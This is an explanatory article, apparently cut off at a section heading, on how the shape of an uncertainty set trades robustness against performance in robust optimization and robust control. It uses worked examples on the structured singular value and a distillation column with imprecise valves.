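# One large uncertainty set or several structured ones: how the choice trades robustness against performance

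## What an uncertainty set is and why its shape matters

Robust optimization and robust control are methods for making decisions with a model that is expected to be partly wrong, such as a buyer's price forecasts, an engineer's equations for an aircraft, or a central bank's estimate of the relation between interest rates and inflation. The decision-maker specifies a set of errors to guard against and picks the decision whose worst result over that set is least bad. This requires no probabilities, unlike the alternative of assigning probabilities to the errors and choosing the decision that does best on average. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, trace much of the motivation for robust optimization to robust control, and date its rapid growth to the late 1990s, when faster algorithms and computers made such problems practical to solve.

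The guarantee no longer holds if an error outside the uncertainty set occurs. But if the set includes combinations of errors that cannot happen, the decision-maker gives up performance to guard against them.

### The worst-case objective

The *nominal model* is the best single description of the system, with every disturbance and model error set to zero. A *disturbance*, written u, is anything that separates the real system from that description: a price above forecast, a gust of wind, a coefficient that someone estimated badly. The *uncertainty set* U is the collection of disturbances that the decision must withstand (some authors call it an ambiguity set, mostly when its members are probability distributions). A *policy* π is a rule for acting. It may be a single purchase, or instructions for every situation a robot could meet. If J(π, u) is the payoff from policy π under disturbance u,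 the *robust policy* is the one that attains

V(U) = max over π of [ min over u in U of J(π, u) ].

The inner step, in the bracket, finds the lowest payoff each policy can get under any disturbance in U. The outer step then picks the policy for which that payoff is highest. This robust policy is guaranteed a payoff of at least V(U) whatever happens inside U. People often describe the inner step as the move of an *adversary*, an imagined opponent who sees the policy and then picks the worst member of the set. When the problem measures cost instead of payoff, max and min change places. The same objective appears in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for policies that act over many steps, with a *rectangular* set, which lets the adversary choose the error for each state and action independently.

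Guarding against disturbances usually lowers performance when there are none. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's term for this loss, the *price of robustness*. It is the performance that a robust solution gives up in the nominal scenario, compared with the best solution for that scenario. A large loss does not prove that the set is a bad one, since guarding against disturbances that do occur can also lower nominal performance. *Conservatism* is a narrower term for performance given up, or a sound policy rejected, because of cases that cannot occur.

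### Larger sets and differently shaped sets

Suppose U lies inside a larger set W. For any fixed policy, the minimum of J over W is no higher than the minimum over U, because the adversary can still choose any element of U. This holds for every policy, so it still holds after maximizing over policies, which gives V(W) ≤ V(U).

The proof needs no assumption about the form of J. It does not show that the larger set is a mistake, because the lower guarantee covers more cases. In an introductory portfolio problem from Bertsimas and colleagues, a bigger set of possible returns lowers both the expected return that the investor can reach and the probability of losing money. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the dilemma for power grids and similar systems, where too large a set can lead to unnecessary infrastructure spending and too small a set may exclude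 the true outcome.

An *unstructured set* limits only the overall size of the error. It typically contains every error whose norm, a single number measuring the whole list of errors at once, stays below some *radius*. A *structured set* also specifies where errors enter, how many can occur together, or how they depend on each other. A *coupling* is a link that prevents errors from all being at their worst together. In feedback control, for instance, *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) combines several norm-bounded errors with variations in named parameters instead of treating everything as one error. Whether a set counts as structured depends partly on what it is compared with. A cap on total error is structured compared with a set that lets every error reach its own maximum, but unstructured compared with one that restricts which errors can occur at all.

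The data often don't determine which shape to use. *RobustOPT* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software system for writing robust optimization models, gives the example of a manufacturer who must buy 20 parts from four suppliers before prices settle. The manufacturer knows each supplier's price range but not whether all four can charge their highest price at once. One uncertainty set allows this, while another keeps the same four ranges but caps the combined increase.

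### A safe action and a risky one

An invented example shows how much the shape of an uncertainty set can matter. A safe action always yields 5. A risky action yields 10 − 4a − 4b, where the disturbances a and b, each between 0 and 1, are the storm damage to a northern road and a southern road.

If both roads can suffer full damage, the worst case for the risky action is a = b = 1, which leaves 2, so the safe action is the robust choice. Suppose instead that there is only ever one storm, with limited damage to spread between the roads, so that a + b cannot exceed 1. The worst case for the risky action is then 10 − 4 = 6, however the damage is split, and the risky action is the robust choice.

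| Uncertainty set | Risky action guarantees | Robust choice | Best guarantee | Payoff of that choice if a = b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0 only | 10 | risky | 10 | 10 |
| a + b at most 1 | 6 | risky | 6 | 10 |
| a and b each up to 1 | 2 | safe | 5 | 5 |

The best guarantee falls from the top of the table to the bottom because each set contains the one above it. The price of robustness is zero with the coupling, because the robust choice is also the nominal one, but rises to 5 without the coupling.

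The coupling might be false. If two storms can strike, the risky action can pay 2, which is 4 less than its supposed guarantee and 3 less than the safe action would have paid. But the coupling only has to be roughly right. If the limit is a + b ≤ s, the risky action guarantees 10 − 4s, which beats the safe action's 5 as long as s is below 1.25. An analyst who believes in the single storm but doubts the exact figure could set s at 1.2 and still take the risky action, with a guarantee of 5.2. Above 1.25, the safe action is the better choice.

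A coupling also has to link errors that appear in the same payoff or constraint. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* gives an example where it does not. Two nonnegative numbers x and y must add to 1 and satisfy px + y ≥ 1 and x + qy ≥ 1. The coefficients p and q lie between ½ and 1½ and always add to 2. Any particular p and q allow a solution: x = 1 if p is at least 1, and y = 1 otherwise. But no single choice of x and y works for every pair. Any positive x violates the constraint containing p when p = ½, and any positive y violates the one containing q when q = ½. Knowing that p and q cannot both be ½ does not help, because the same choice must work in each case. Being able to choose x and y after seeing the coefficients would help.

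### Three harms of a broad set

People often call a broad uncertainty set "too conservative" without specifying which of at least three problems they mean, and these problems need different remedies.

A broad uncertainty set can make a guarantee more pessimistic without changing the decision. If the safe payoff in the example were 1 instead of 5, the risky action would win with or without the coupling, and the broad set would only lower the guaranteed payoff from 6 to 2. The same thing happens in Jin and colleagues' portfolio example, where an investor has put half the money in each of two assets whose return errors can reach 3 and 4 percentage points. The worst loss on the same portfolio is 3.50 points if each error can reach its limit independently, but 2.69 if an ellipse ties the errors together. An understated guarantee can still do damage if someone uses it to decide how much cash to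 hold in reserve or whether to go ahead at all.

With the original payoffs, the broad set makes the decision-maker take the safe action and forgo the better one. Whether an overly broad set has this effect depends on the other numbers in the problem. Jin and colleagues show this with two suppliers whose surcharges move in opposite directions. When one charges ξ, the other charges 1 − ξ, with ξ between 0 and 1. The first supplier also adds a fixed premium. A buyer who ignores the link and assumes both surcharges can peak together will overstate the worst-case cost of splitting the order. With a premium of 2, this error does not change the decision, because buying everything from the second supplier is best either way, with a worst-case cost of 1. With no premium, an even split cancels the variation in the surcharges and always costs ½. The buyer who ignores the link calculates a worst-case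 cost of 1 for every split and so has no reason to prefer the even one.

Their larger case shows both harms in turn. A service provider spreads 20 blocks of work over five sites whose costs depend on common factors. With a cap on the combined size of the factors' movements, the best plan has a guaranteed cost of 8,389 yuan. Letting each factor reach its limit independently raises the worst-case cost of that plan to 10,336 yuan. So far the plan is the same and only the guarantee is more pessimistic. If the provider then reoptimizes against the broader set, it moves 7.77 of the 20 blocks and lowers the worst-case cost over that set to 9,761 yuan. If the combined cap was right, the move gained nothing in the worst case, because the original plan already had the lowest worst-case cost over the cases that could occur.

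An uncertainty set can be far too large in one direction and omit another entirely. Suppose the safe action is a contract with a firm that could go bankrupt, so that it really pays 5 − 5c, but the uncertainty set omits c. The broad set for a and b leads the decision-maker to choose the contract. If the firm fails completely, c = 1 and the contract pays nothing, while the risky action would have paid at least 2 under any storm. Enlarging the set for a and b cannot fix this. The inequality V(W) ≤ V(U) does not reveal the problem either, because it concerns only the disturbances included in the sets.

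*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) gives an example in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, and each unit of unmet demand costs a further 4. Demand is usually low, with occasional very large orders. With 100 simulated demands as the nominal distribution, the best order is 24 units. The paper then computes robust orders for two uncertainty sets around that distribution. One set caps how much more likely any outcome can become, which lowers the order to 18. The other limits the chi-squared distance, which adds up squared differences in probability, and this raises the order to 44. Compared with the nominal order, ordering 18 leaves the shop with a longer tail of large losses and is less robust by the chi-squared measure. Ordering 44 protects against high demand but cuts the expected profit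 under the nominal distribution from 13.2 to 3.3.

Neither of those sets includes any information about what causes demand. Each limits only the distance from the nominal distribution, but it still has a shape, because the choice of distance measure determines which errors count as large.

*Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims, 2001) made a related complaint about robust methods in monetary policy. The studies it criticized guarded carefully against errors in the coefficients of an approximate model but ignored the lower bound on interest rates, and with it the danger of a deflation that the central bank could no longer control. Sims feared that "the rhetoric of robustness" would draw attention away from the uncertainties that were hardest to model. He admitted that his examples reflected his own view of what mattered most, but the problem does not depend on them. *Modeling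 Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Williams, 2003) found a similar problem in an interest-rate rule that could resist shocks of a given size and still fail after a small change in the model's parameters.

### Why broad sets remain in use

The simplest reason to use separate ranges for a and b is that they require less knowledge. An analyst can set them from records of each road, but justifying a + b ≤ 1 requires knowing how the two roads behave together in bad weather, and there may be few or no records of that. Leaving out this coupling causes a definite loss of performance, but getting it wrong causes losses in exactly the conditions the robust policy was meant to handle.

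The portfolio problem in Bertsimas and colleagues gives some support to this caution. They compared three sets built from 300 past monthly returns on ten assets. Two of the sets used information about how the assets had moved together, one through covariances and the other through averages over past months. The third used only a range for each asset and a cap on the total deviation, and it typically produced more conservative portfolios than the other two on the original data. When they altered every past return by a random amount of up to 2%, the third set's results hardly changed. The results of the other two changed substantially, though they were still better in places. This was a single random trial, which they describe as typical. It suggests that some of what looks like conservatism on the data used to build a set is protection against errors in those data.

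The other reason shape matters is computation. When a and b have separate ranges and the payoff is linear, the worst case puts each disturbance at the bad end of its range, so finding it takes no search. Structure can make the inner minimization much harder for some types of problem. For linear problems, Bertsimas and colleagues report that most uncertainty sets of practical interest remain tractable. For quadratic constraints, standard methods can solve the problem when the errors lie in a single ellipsoid, but an intersection of several ellipsoids makes it NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Semidefinite problems, which optimize over matrices and are common in control design, are generally intractable with ellipsoidal or polyhedral sets, though an unstructured set with a bound on its norm is one exception.

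Ben-Tal and Nemirovski noted that a set with simple geometry keeps the calculation manageable, but one that is too simple cannot represent the actual uncertainty. For linear programs, they chose intersections of finitely many ellipsoids, which can approximate many more complicated sets and still lead to problems that solvers of the time could handle at large scale.

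## A feedback loop with two separate errors

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and adjusts the system's input in response, as a thermostat does with a boiler. Feedback can also make a system unstable. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, a small noise gets louder each time it goes round the loop, until it becomes a howl. A controller that works well on the nominal model may make the real system unstable in a similar way, so engineers want to know how large the model's errors can get before this happens. When the errors arise in two different components, the calculated limit can depend enormously on whether the uncertainty set keeps them separate.

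### Redrawing the loop

Take a loop in which the motor and the sensor both differ slightly from their models. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, redraw such loops as two connected blocks. The block Δ contains only the errors. The block M contains everything known, which means the nominal model, the controller and the connections between them. If z lists the signals entering the errors and w lists the signals leaving them, then

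z = Mw and w = Δz.

Each entry of M is the gain from one error's output to the input of the same or another error. M also includes the engineer's estimate of each error's likely size at each frequency, scaled so that the largest expected error always has size 1. At any one frequency, the entries are complex numbers. An entry's magnitude is how much it amplifies a sine wave, and its angle shows how far it shifts the wave in time.

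The motor and sensor errors each act only on their own component's signal, so Δ is a diagonal matrix with entries δ₁ and δ₂. A nonzero off-diagonal entry would mean that the signal in one component caused an error in the other. An unstructured set also includes matrices with such entries.

Combining the two equations gives (I − MΔ)z = 0, where I is the identity matrix. If det(I − MΔ) is not zero, the only solution is z = 0, and nothing circulates unless an outside signal drives the loop. If the determinant is zero, there are solutions of any size, so a signal can keep circulating with no input. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) uses a zero determinant as its definition of instability for a loop of constant matrices.

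For systems that change over time, we only need to check for this borderline case at every frequency. Wu proves this in *Robust Control* for stable M and Δ, provided that the set also contains scaled-down versions of its errors. The loop is stable when there is no error, so if some error makes it unstable, a smaller version of that error must put it exactly on the border, where the determinant is zero at some frequency.

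### The small-gain test

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its largest singular value, σ̄, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. By the *small-gain theorem*, the loop is stable for every Δ of size up to 1 if and only if σ̄(M) is below 1 at every frequency.

One direction is easy to prove. If σ̄(M) is below 1 and σ̄(Δ) is at most 1, then MΔz is shorter than z for every nonzero z, so no such signal can come back unchanged.

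The other direction requires an error that destabilizes the loop whenever σ = σ̄(M) is 1 or more. There are vectors u and v of length 1 such that Mv = σu. Let Δ = (1/σ)vu*, where u* is the conjugate transpose of u. This Δ turns u into v/σ, which M turns back into u, so the signal u sustains itself. This Δ has size 1/σ, and no smaller error can do the same. Dahleh and colleagues complete the proof by building a stable system that behaves like this Δ at the chosen frequency. The test is therefore exact, but only if Δ can be any matrix of the given size.

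Now suppose that M has the rows (0, a) and (0, 0), with a positive. For a general Δ,

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − aΔ₂₁,

where Δ₂₁ is the entry that carries the signal at the first error's input to the second error's output. A full matrix with Δ₂₁ = 1/a and zeros elsewhere destabilizes the loop, as the small-gain theorem predicts, since σ̄(M) = a. But in a diagonal Δ this entry is zero and the determinant is always 1, so no pair of separate errors can destabilize the loop, however large they are. The second error feeds the first, but nothing leads back from the first to the second, so there is no closed path for a signal to follow.

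With a = 100, the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.01, even though the loop would remain stable under separate errors of any size. This mismatch grows without limit as a increases. Doyle meant this when he wrote in 1985 that the norm test "could be arbitrarily conservative" for structured errors.

The same formula shows the danger of relying on the structure. If a small part of the first component's signal leaks into the second, through a shared power supply for example, Δ₂₁ is no longer zero. With a = 100, a leak of 0.01 is enough to destabilize a loop that would be stable under diagonal errors of any size.

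### The structured singular value

Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a replacement for σ̄(M) that takes the structure into account. The *structured singular value*, written μ(M), is defined by

1/μ(M) = the smallest σ̄(Δ), among matrices Δ with the given structure, for which det(I − MΔ) = 0.

If no such Δ exists, μ(M) is zero. The loop is stable for every structured error of size up to 1 if and only if μ(M) is below 1 at every frequency. μ(M) depends on the structure of Δ as well as on M.

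When Δ can be any matrix, μ equals σ̄(M). At the opposite extreme, when all the errors must be equal, so that Δ = δI, it equals the spectral radius ρ(M), the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue of M. Other block-diagonal structures lie between these two, which gives

ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M).

The table shows, for three matrices, the smallest destabilizing error under each assumption. The matrix in the middle row comes from Treil's *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value μ and Its Upper Bound*, with 100 in place of a general large number.

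| Rows of M | Errors always equal | Errors separate | Any matrix Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100), (0, 0) | none | none | 0.01 |
| (1, 100), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| (1, 1), (−1, −1) | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, treating Δ as an arbitrary matrix adds no conservatism, but assuming that the two errors are equal is dangerous. The determinant is 1 − δ₁ + δ₂, which is always 1 if the errors are equal but is zero when δ₁ = ½ and δ₂ = −½.

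### Tightening the bound by scaling

The two bounds can be very far apart, but a change of units often brings the upper one down. Let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. If Δ is also diagonal, then DΔ = ΔD, and so

det(I − MΔ) = det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ).

Replacing M by DMD⁻¹ therefore does not change which errors destabilize the loop, so μ stays the same, although σ̄ can change. Because μ never exceeds σ̄, σ̄(DMD⁻¹) is an upper bound on μ(M) for every D. The *scaled bound* is the lowest value that σ̄(DMD⁻¹) can reach or approach as D varies.

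In the example with rows (0, a) and (0, 0), let D have diagonal entries d and 1. Then DMD⁻¹ has rows (0, da) and (0, 0), and its largest singular value is da. As d shrinks, this upper bound on μ falls towards the true value, zero. The same scaling turns the middle matrix in the table into one with rows (1, 100d) and (0, 1), whose largest singular value falls towards 1. This scaling is not valid for a full Δ, because DΔ = ΔD does not generally hold.

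The best D is also easy to find. Packard and Doyle show that a bound β holds for some scaling exactly when M\*PM − β²P is negative definite for some positive matrix P of the same diagonal form. This condition is linear in P, so the search is a convex problem and cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

### Performance as one more error

Engineers usually need more than stability. For instance, they may need to limit the tracking error that a disturbance can cause, whatever the model errors turn out to be. They can turn this *robust performance* requirement into another stability test.

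After suitable weighting, the requirement is that the gain F from the disturbance to the tracking error stays below 1. By the small-gain theorem, this holds exactly when the loop would remain stable if any imaginary block Δₚ of size up to 1 carried the tracking error back to the disturbance. The engineer adds Δₚ to the real errors and computes μ for the enlarged structure. Packard and Doyle prove that this works by splitting the determinant of the enlarged loop into two factors:

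det(I − M₂₂Δ) × det(I − FΔₚ).

Here M₂₂ is the part of M that connects the real errors to each other. If the left factor is never zero, the real errors cannot destabilize the loop. If the right factor is never zero either, F stays below 1 for all real errors. Testing whether μ of the whole matrix is below 1 therefore checks both requirements. Doyle called this theorem "the real payoff" of using μ. Structure also matters when the system has only one real error, because the performance block counts as a second.

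For one control loop with one model error, let t be the weighted gain from the error's output back to its input, which must be below 1 for robust stability. Let s be the weighted gain from disturbance to tracking error in the nominal model, which must be below 1 for nominal performance. Wu shows that μ = t + s, so robust performance requires this sum to be below 1 at every frequency. A controller with t = s = 0.6 meets both separate conditions but fails the robust performance test, because the sum is 1.2.

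The small-gain test can reject a good controller when applied to the enlarged loop without scaling. Suppose t = s = 0.4, so that μ is 0.8, and the gain of the controlled system is 0.1 at that frequency. The off-diagonal entries of Wu's matrix then have magnitudes 4 and 0.04, and its largest singular value is about 4.04. The gain of 0.1 depends on the units of the input and output, so changing the units would change this result but not the controller's performance.

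### Designing a controller

The calculations so far assume a given controller. In *μ-synthesis* the engineer looks for the controller K that makes μ as small as possible, or in practice makes the scaled bound as small as possible. The usual method, called *D–K iteration*, alternates between two steps:

1. Hold D fixed and find the controller that minimizes the highest value of σ̄(DMD⁻¹) over all frequencies. This is a standard problem in *H∞ control*, the branch of control theory that minimizes a system's worst-case gain.
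2. Hold the controller fixed, find the best D at each frequency, and fit a stable transfer function to the results.

Engineers know how to solve each step on its own, but the combined problem is not convex, and the alternation can stop short of the best controller. Doyle gives a small example with one controller parameter q and one scaling parameter d. The best choice is q = 0, where μ is 1. For a fixed d, the first step sets q = d², and for a fixed q, the second sets d = √q. If the alternation starts at q = d = 1, neither step changes either value, and the bound stays at √2, about 1.41.

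Engineers still have no direct way to find the controller with the lowest μ, but D–K iteration works well in practice, according to *Design of Input-Output Observers for a Population of Systems* (2025). The paper applies it to observers, which estimate signals that aren't measured directly, so that one design covers a population of slightly different devices. *Iteratively Convex Frequency Data-Driven Synthesis of Structured MIMO Controllers* (2026) uses a similar alternation on frequency-response data. It replaces D with a more general matrix called a multiplier and must start from a controller that already stabilizes the loop. *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (2025) extends the theory to equations that can describe systems spread out in space, such as flexible beams.

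### What the structure costs to compute

The largest singular value is routine to compute, but μ is NP-hard to compute exactly. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved this in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) for structures with real-valued errors, alone or mixed with complex ones. They showed how to rewrite a hard type of quadratic optimization problem as a μ problem, where the ranges of the variables become the errors and the objective becomes the performance requirement. Toker and Özbay proved the result for purely complex errors in *On the Complexity of Purely Complex μ Computation* (1998). Research has therefore concentrated on bounds on μ, as *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes.

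The scaled bound is exact for up to three separate complex blocks. Some structures also have *repeated* blocks, where the same unknown number appears in several places. For these, Wu states that the bound is exact if twice the number of repeated blocks plus the number of full blocks is at most 3. Above 3, the bound can be too high. Packard and Doyle describe a matrix with four separate errors for which the bound is 1 but μ is about 0.873. For one repeated block and two others, they find matrices where μ is 1 but the bound is arbitrarily close to 1 + √2, about 2.41.

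For complex errors without repetition, Treil constructed a sequence of ever larger matrices for which the ratio between the bound and μ grows without limit. An earlier result by Alexandre Megretski shows that the ratio can grow no faster than in proportion to the size of the matrix. Researchers had come to suspect that it could never exceed some fixed number, perhaps 2, after Doyle reported in 1985 that extensive numerical experiments had not found a gap of more than about 15%. Treil suspected that the ratio grows at a rate closer to the logarithm of the matrix size, which would explain why the experiments had found only small gaps.

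An upper bound that is too high makes the analysis conservative. The engineer may reject a sound controller but, at least at the frequencies tested, will not accept one that an allowed error could destabilize. Software such as *dkpy* (2025), a Python package for μ-analysis and D–K iteration, evaluates the bound only at chosen frequencies, so it could miss a narrow peak between two of them.

Lower bounds complement the scaled bound because they come from actual errors that destabilize the loop. If the two bounds nearly meet, the engineer knows μ well enough without computing it exactly. Packard and Doyle's method for finding a lower bound repeatedly multiplies a vector by M and its conjugate transpose, adjusting it to fit the structure each time. It sometimes fails to converge or stops at too low a value. But the French aerospace laboratory ONERA compared such methods on benchmark problems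 and found that the best give very accurate results with little computing time. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) adapts the method to experiments, using the system's measured responses to choose the next input signal.

### Errors that are real numbers

Many model errors are errors in physical constants, such as a mass or a spring's stiffness. These errors are real numbers, but the scaled bound treats each one as a complex number, which can also shift a signal in time. Suppose there is one error, δ, and M = i at some frequency. The loop reaches the border of instability when 1 − iδ = 0, which requires δ = −i. A complex error of size 1 satisfies this but no real error does, so μ is 1 if the error can be complex and 0 if it must be real.

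Doyle developed a tighter bound for real parameters, but warned that with more than one of them it could still be far above μ. Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that even deciding whether μ is zero is NP-hard when the errors are real. An estimate guaranteed to lie within a fixed multiple of μ, however large, would be zero exactly when μ is zero, so no efficient algorithm can give that guarantee unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. For complex errors, Megretski's result shows that the scaled bound does give such a guarantee. Fu's later note, *Approximation of Complex μ*, left open whether an efficient algorithm could estimate complex μ to within a fixed percentage.

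These results concern worst cases. Braatz and colleagues stressed that good approximations might still be possible for typical problems, and engineers use real parameters in practice.

Araga, Natu and HosseinNia (2026), in *Structured μ-Synthesis for Nanopositioners under Payload-Induced Uncertainties*, measured both what structure gains and what it costs. Their device positions small objects with a piezoelectric actuator, and its resonances shift with the weight it carries. Adding mass lowered the main resonance from 179 to 156 Hz. They designed a controller of the same form for each of three uncertainty sets:

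| Uncertainty set | μ achieved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All variation merged into one block | 2.54 | 8 seconds |
| Main resonance separate, the rest merged | 1.31 | 490 seconds |
| Three resonances separate, the rest merged | 1 | 3,092 seconds |

With the merged set, the guarantee covers errors only up to about 39% (1/2.54) of their modelled size. The most detailed set gave a controller that met the requirement for all the modelled errors, but the calculation took almost 400 times as long.

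All three controllers reduced the main resonance by about 10 decibels, a factor of roughly three, so the extra structure did not improve the damping there. Its benefit was a guarantee that covered the whole set, without the large amplification at other frequencies predicted with the merged set. In simulation, Araga and colleagues also checked the last controller against the responses they had measured under different loads, and found it stable with a wide margin. They had not yet tested it on the device.

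## A distillation column with imprecise valves

Separating the errors improved the guarantee for Araga and colleagues' nanopositioner, but it does not always help. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) analyses a distillation column whose valves deliver somewhat more or less flow than the controller commands. Merging the two errors into a single block makes no difference with one choice of valves, but makes a sound controller look unusable with another.

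### The column

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the light component, which boils more easily, collects at the top. The column in the study takes a feed that is half light and half heavy. Its top product should be 99% light and its bottom product 1% light.

A reboiler at the bottom turns some of the liquid back into vapour, the *boilup*. A condenser at the top liquefies the vapour and returns most of it to the column as *reflux*. The rest leaves as the top product, the *distillate*. In the first arrangement Skogestad and colleagues studied, the controller adjusts reflux and boilup, while separate level controllers set the product flows so that nothing accumulates. The change in distillate flow therefore equals the change in boilup minus the change in reflux.

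If L and V are the changes in reflux and boilup, the light fractions of the two products eventually change by

top = 0.878L − 0.864V and bottom = 1.082L − 1.096V.

The column responds gradually, with a time constant of 75 minutes. Raising reflux by 1 and lowering boilup by 1 changes the top by 1.742 and the bottom by 2.178. Raising both by 1 changes the top by only 0.014 and the bottom by −0.014. The plant's *condition number*, the ratio of its largest gain to its smallest, is 141.7. Engineers call a plant with a high condition number *ill-conditioned*.

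The difference in gain comes from conservation of matter. Half the feed is light, so the distillate flow has to stay close to half the feed flow. If it rises above that, heavy material must leave at the top, and if it falls below, light material must leave at the bottom. Raising reflux and boilup together doesn't change the product flows and makes both products only slightly purer.

### An error of 20% in each flow

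The uncertainty set allows each flow to change by up to 20% more or less than the controller's command. This error is smaller than it sounds because it applies to the change in flow, not to the flow itself. Skogestad and Lundström (1990), in *Mu-Optimal LV-Control of Distillation Columns*, give the example of raising a flow from 100 to 110 with a meter accurate to 1%. The flow might actually go from 101 to 109, a change of 8 instead of 10. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, thought it unlikely that a chemical plant could get this error much below 10%. For fast changes the set allows larger errors, up to 100% at one radian per minute, which covers a delay of about a minute.

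The controller must bring the compositions to their targets with a time constant of about 20 minutes and never amplify a disturbance more than twofold, for any valve error within the modelled range. It meets these requirements if μ, the structured singular value with performance included, stays below 1. If μ is 4, valve errors a quarter of the modelled size could push the weighted tracking error to four times its limit.

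### Inverting the model

The obvious way to control the two compositions independently is to multiply the desired changes by the inverse of the plant's gain matrix. If the valves were perfect, each composition would follow its own target with a time constant of 1.43 minutes, much faster than required.

Suppose the target for the top rises by one unit, say a hundredth of a percentage point, and the target for the bottom stays put. Inverting the two equations above gives an increase of 39.9 in reflux and 39.4 in boilup, in hundredths of a percent of the feed flow. These large changes nearly cancel, so the distillate flow falls by only 0.5. Now suppose the valves change reflux by 20% too much and boilup by 20% too little. The actual increases are 47.9 and 31.5, and the distillate flow falls by 16.4. Without correction, the top would rise by 14.8 units instead of 1, and the bottom by 17.3 instead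 of 0.

Feedback eventually corrects the error, but in Skogestad and colleagues' simulation, both compositions climbed to about 6 before settling at 1 and 0. The controller's μ is 5.78, and retuning the controller to minimize μ only reduces it to 3.29.

Testing performance and stability separately would miss the problem. The inverse-based controller passes both tests comfortably, scoring 0.50 for performance without errors and 0.53 for stability with them. In a single loop, μ at each frequency is the sum of these two quantities, so it could not exceed 1.03. But the column has two inputs and two outputs, so the valve errors can redirect a large input from the plant's weakest direction to its strongest.

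A cruder controller with two single loops does better. One loop adjusts reflux according to the top composition, and the other adjusts boilup according to the bottom composition. The controller never relies on large opposing effects, so valve errors hardly change its response, but it also does little to compensate for the plant's uneven gains. Disturbances die away with a time constant of 0.21 minutes in the strong direction and 30 minutes in the weak one. The controller's μ is 1.70, and a more elaborate version with six tuning parameters reaches 1.34.

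The controller that Skogestad and colleagues designed to minimize μ reaches a value of 1.06, slightly above the limit of 1. It compensates for only a small part of the difference in gain. *Optimality of SVD controllers* (Hovd, Braatz and Skogestad, 1996) reports a slightly better controller, found with later software, that reaches 0.978.

### Why merging the errors makes no difference here

Merging the valve errors into one full block adds cases where a change in one flow disturbs the other. Skogestad and colleagues used the full block for convenience when they analysed reflux and boilup, then found that independent errors gave the same values of μ.

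The example above suggests why. The controller commands both flows to rise by about 40. With errors of 20% in opposite directions, reflux rises by 8 more than commanded and boilup by 8 less, and the plant is most sensitive to errors in this direction. A full matrix of the same size could not produce a larger error for this command, or one in a more harmful direction. So the extra cases it allows are no worse than one that independent valves can already produce. Hovd and colleagues offer a similar explanation, without proof, for the controller that scores 0.978.

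The harm depends on the two flow errors having opposite signs. If both flows changed by 20% too much, their effects would still nearly cancel, and the compositions would move only 20% too far.

### Adjusting the distillate flow instead of reflux

In the second arrangement, the controller sets distillate flow and boilup, and a level controller adjusts reflux to match. The column is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 70.8, but one valve now acts almost entirely in the strong direction and the other almost entirely in the weak one.

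For the same change in targets, the inverse-based controller commands a 0.5 decrease in distillate flow and a 39.4 increase in boilup. If distillate flow changes by 20% too much and boilup by 20% too little, the top rises by 0.98 units instead of 1 and the bottom by 0.22 instead of 0. The error in boilup is still large, but the plant is insensitive to it. The error in distillate flow is small because the controller now sets that flow directly, rather than as the difference between two large changes.

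Skogestad and colleagues give the following scores for the two arrangements:

| Flows adjusted | Controller | μ, independent errors | μ, one full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup | Inverse-based | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup | Two single loops | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Reflux and boilup | μ-optimal | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Distillate and boilup | Inverse-based | 0.95 | about 4.1 |
| Distillate and boilup | Inverse-based, retuned | 0.63 | not reported |
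| Distillate and boilup | Two single loops | 1.15 | not reported |

The inverse-based controller in the fourth row passes with independent errors and fails badly with a full block. The full block includes an error that adds 20% of any change in boilup to the distillate flow. In the example, this would move the distillate flow by a further 7.9 when the controller commanded a change of only 0.5. The top composition would miss its target by 6.9 units and the bottom by 8.5. This error could occur only if changing the heat supplied at the bottom of the column disturbed the distillate valve at the top. Skogestad and colleagues note that actuators placed very close together might influence each other like this, but they consider those on their column independent.

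Even a small leak would matter, since 1.3% of the boilup change is as large as the change in distillate flow the controller intended.

The two arrangements also show that a high condition number does not reliably indicate trouble when the errors are independent. Skogestad and Morari recommend the *relative gain* instead, the gain from an input to an output with the other loops open, divided by the gain with the other loops closed and controlling perfectly. It is about 35 for reflux and boilup but 0.45 for distillate and boilup. The condition number measures sensitivity to a full block of errors, which often does not occur in practice, according to the textbook *Introduction to Multivariable Control*.

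Merging can also make the stability test misleading. With two single loops adjusting distillate flow and boilup, the column is stable for all independent errors in the set, and the stability score is only 0.37. Skogestad and colleagues found that a full block would wrongly predict instability for very small valve errors.

These comparisons show that an engineer who merged the errors would reject a sound controller. How much performance a replacement would lose is unknown, because Skogestad and colleagues did not report a controller designed against the full block for this arrangement. Such a controller would probably have to avoid large changes in boilup, because a fifth of each change could end up in the distillate flow, so it would correct the purity of both products more slowly. The engineer might also miss the benefit of switching valves. With independent errors, the retuned inverse-based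 controller scores 0.63, far better than any controller found for reflux and boilup.

### Where the error enters

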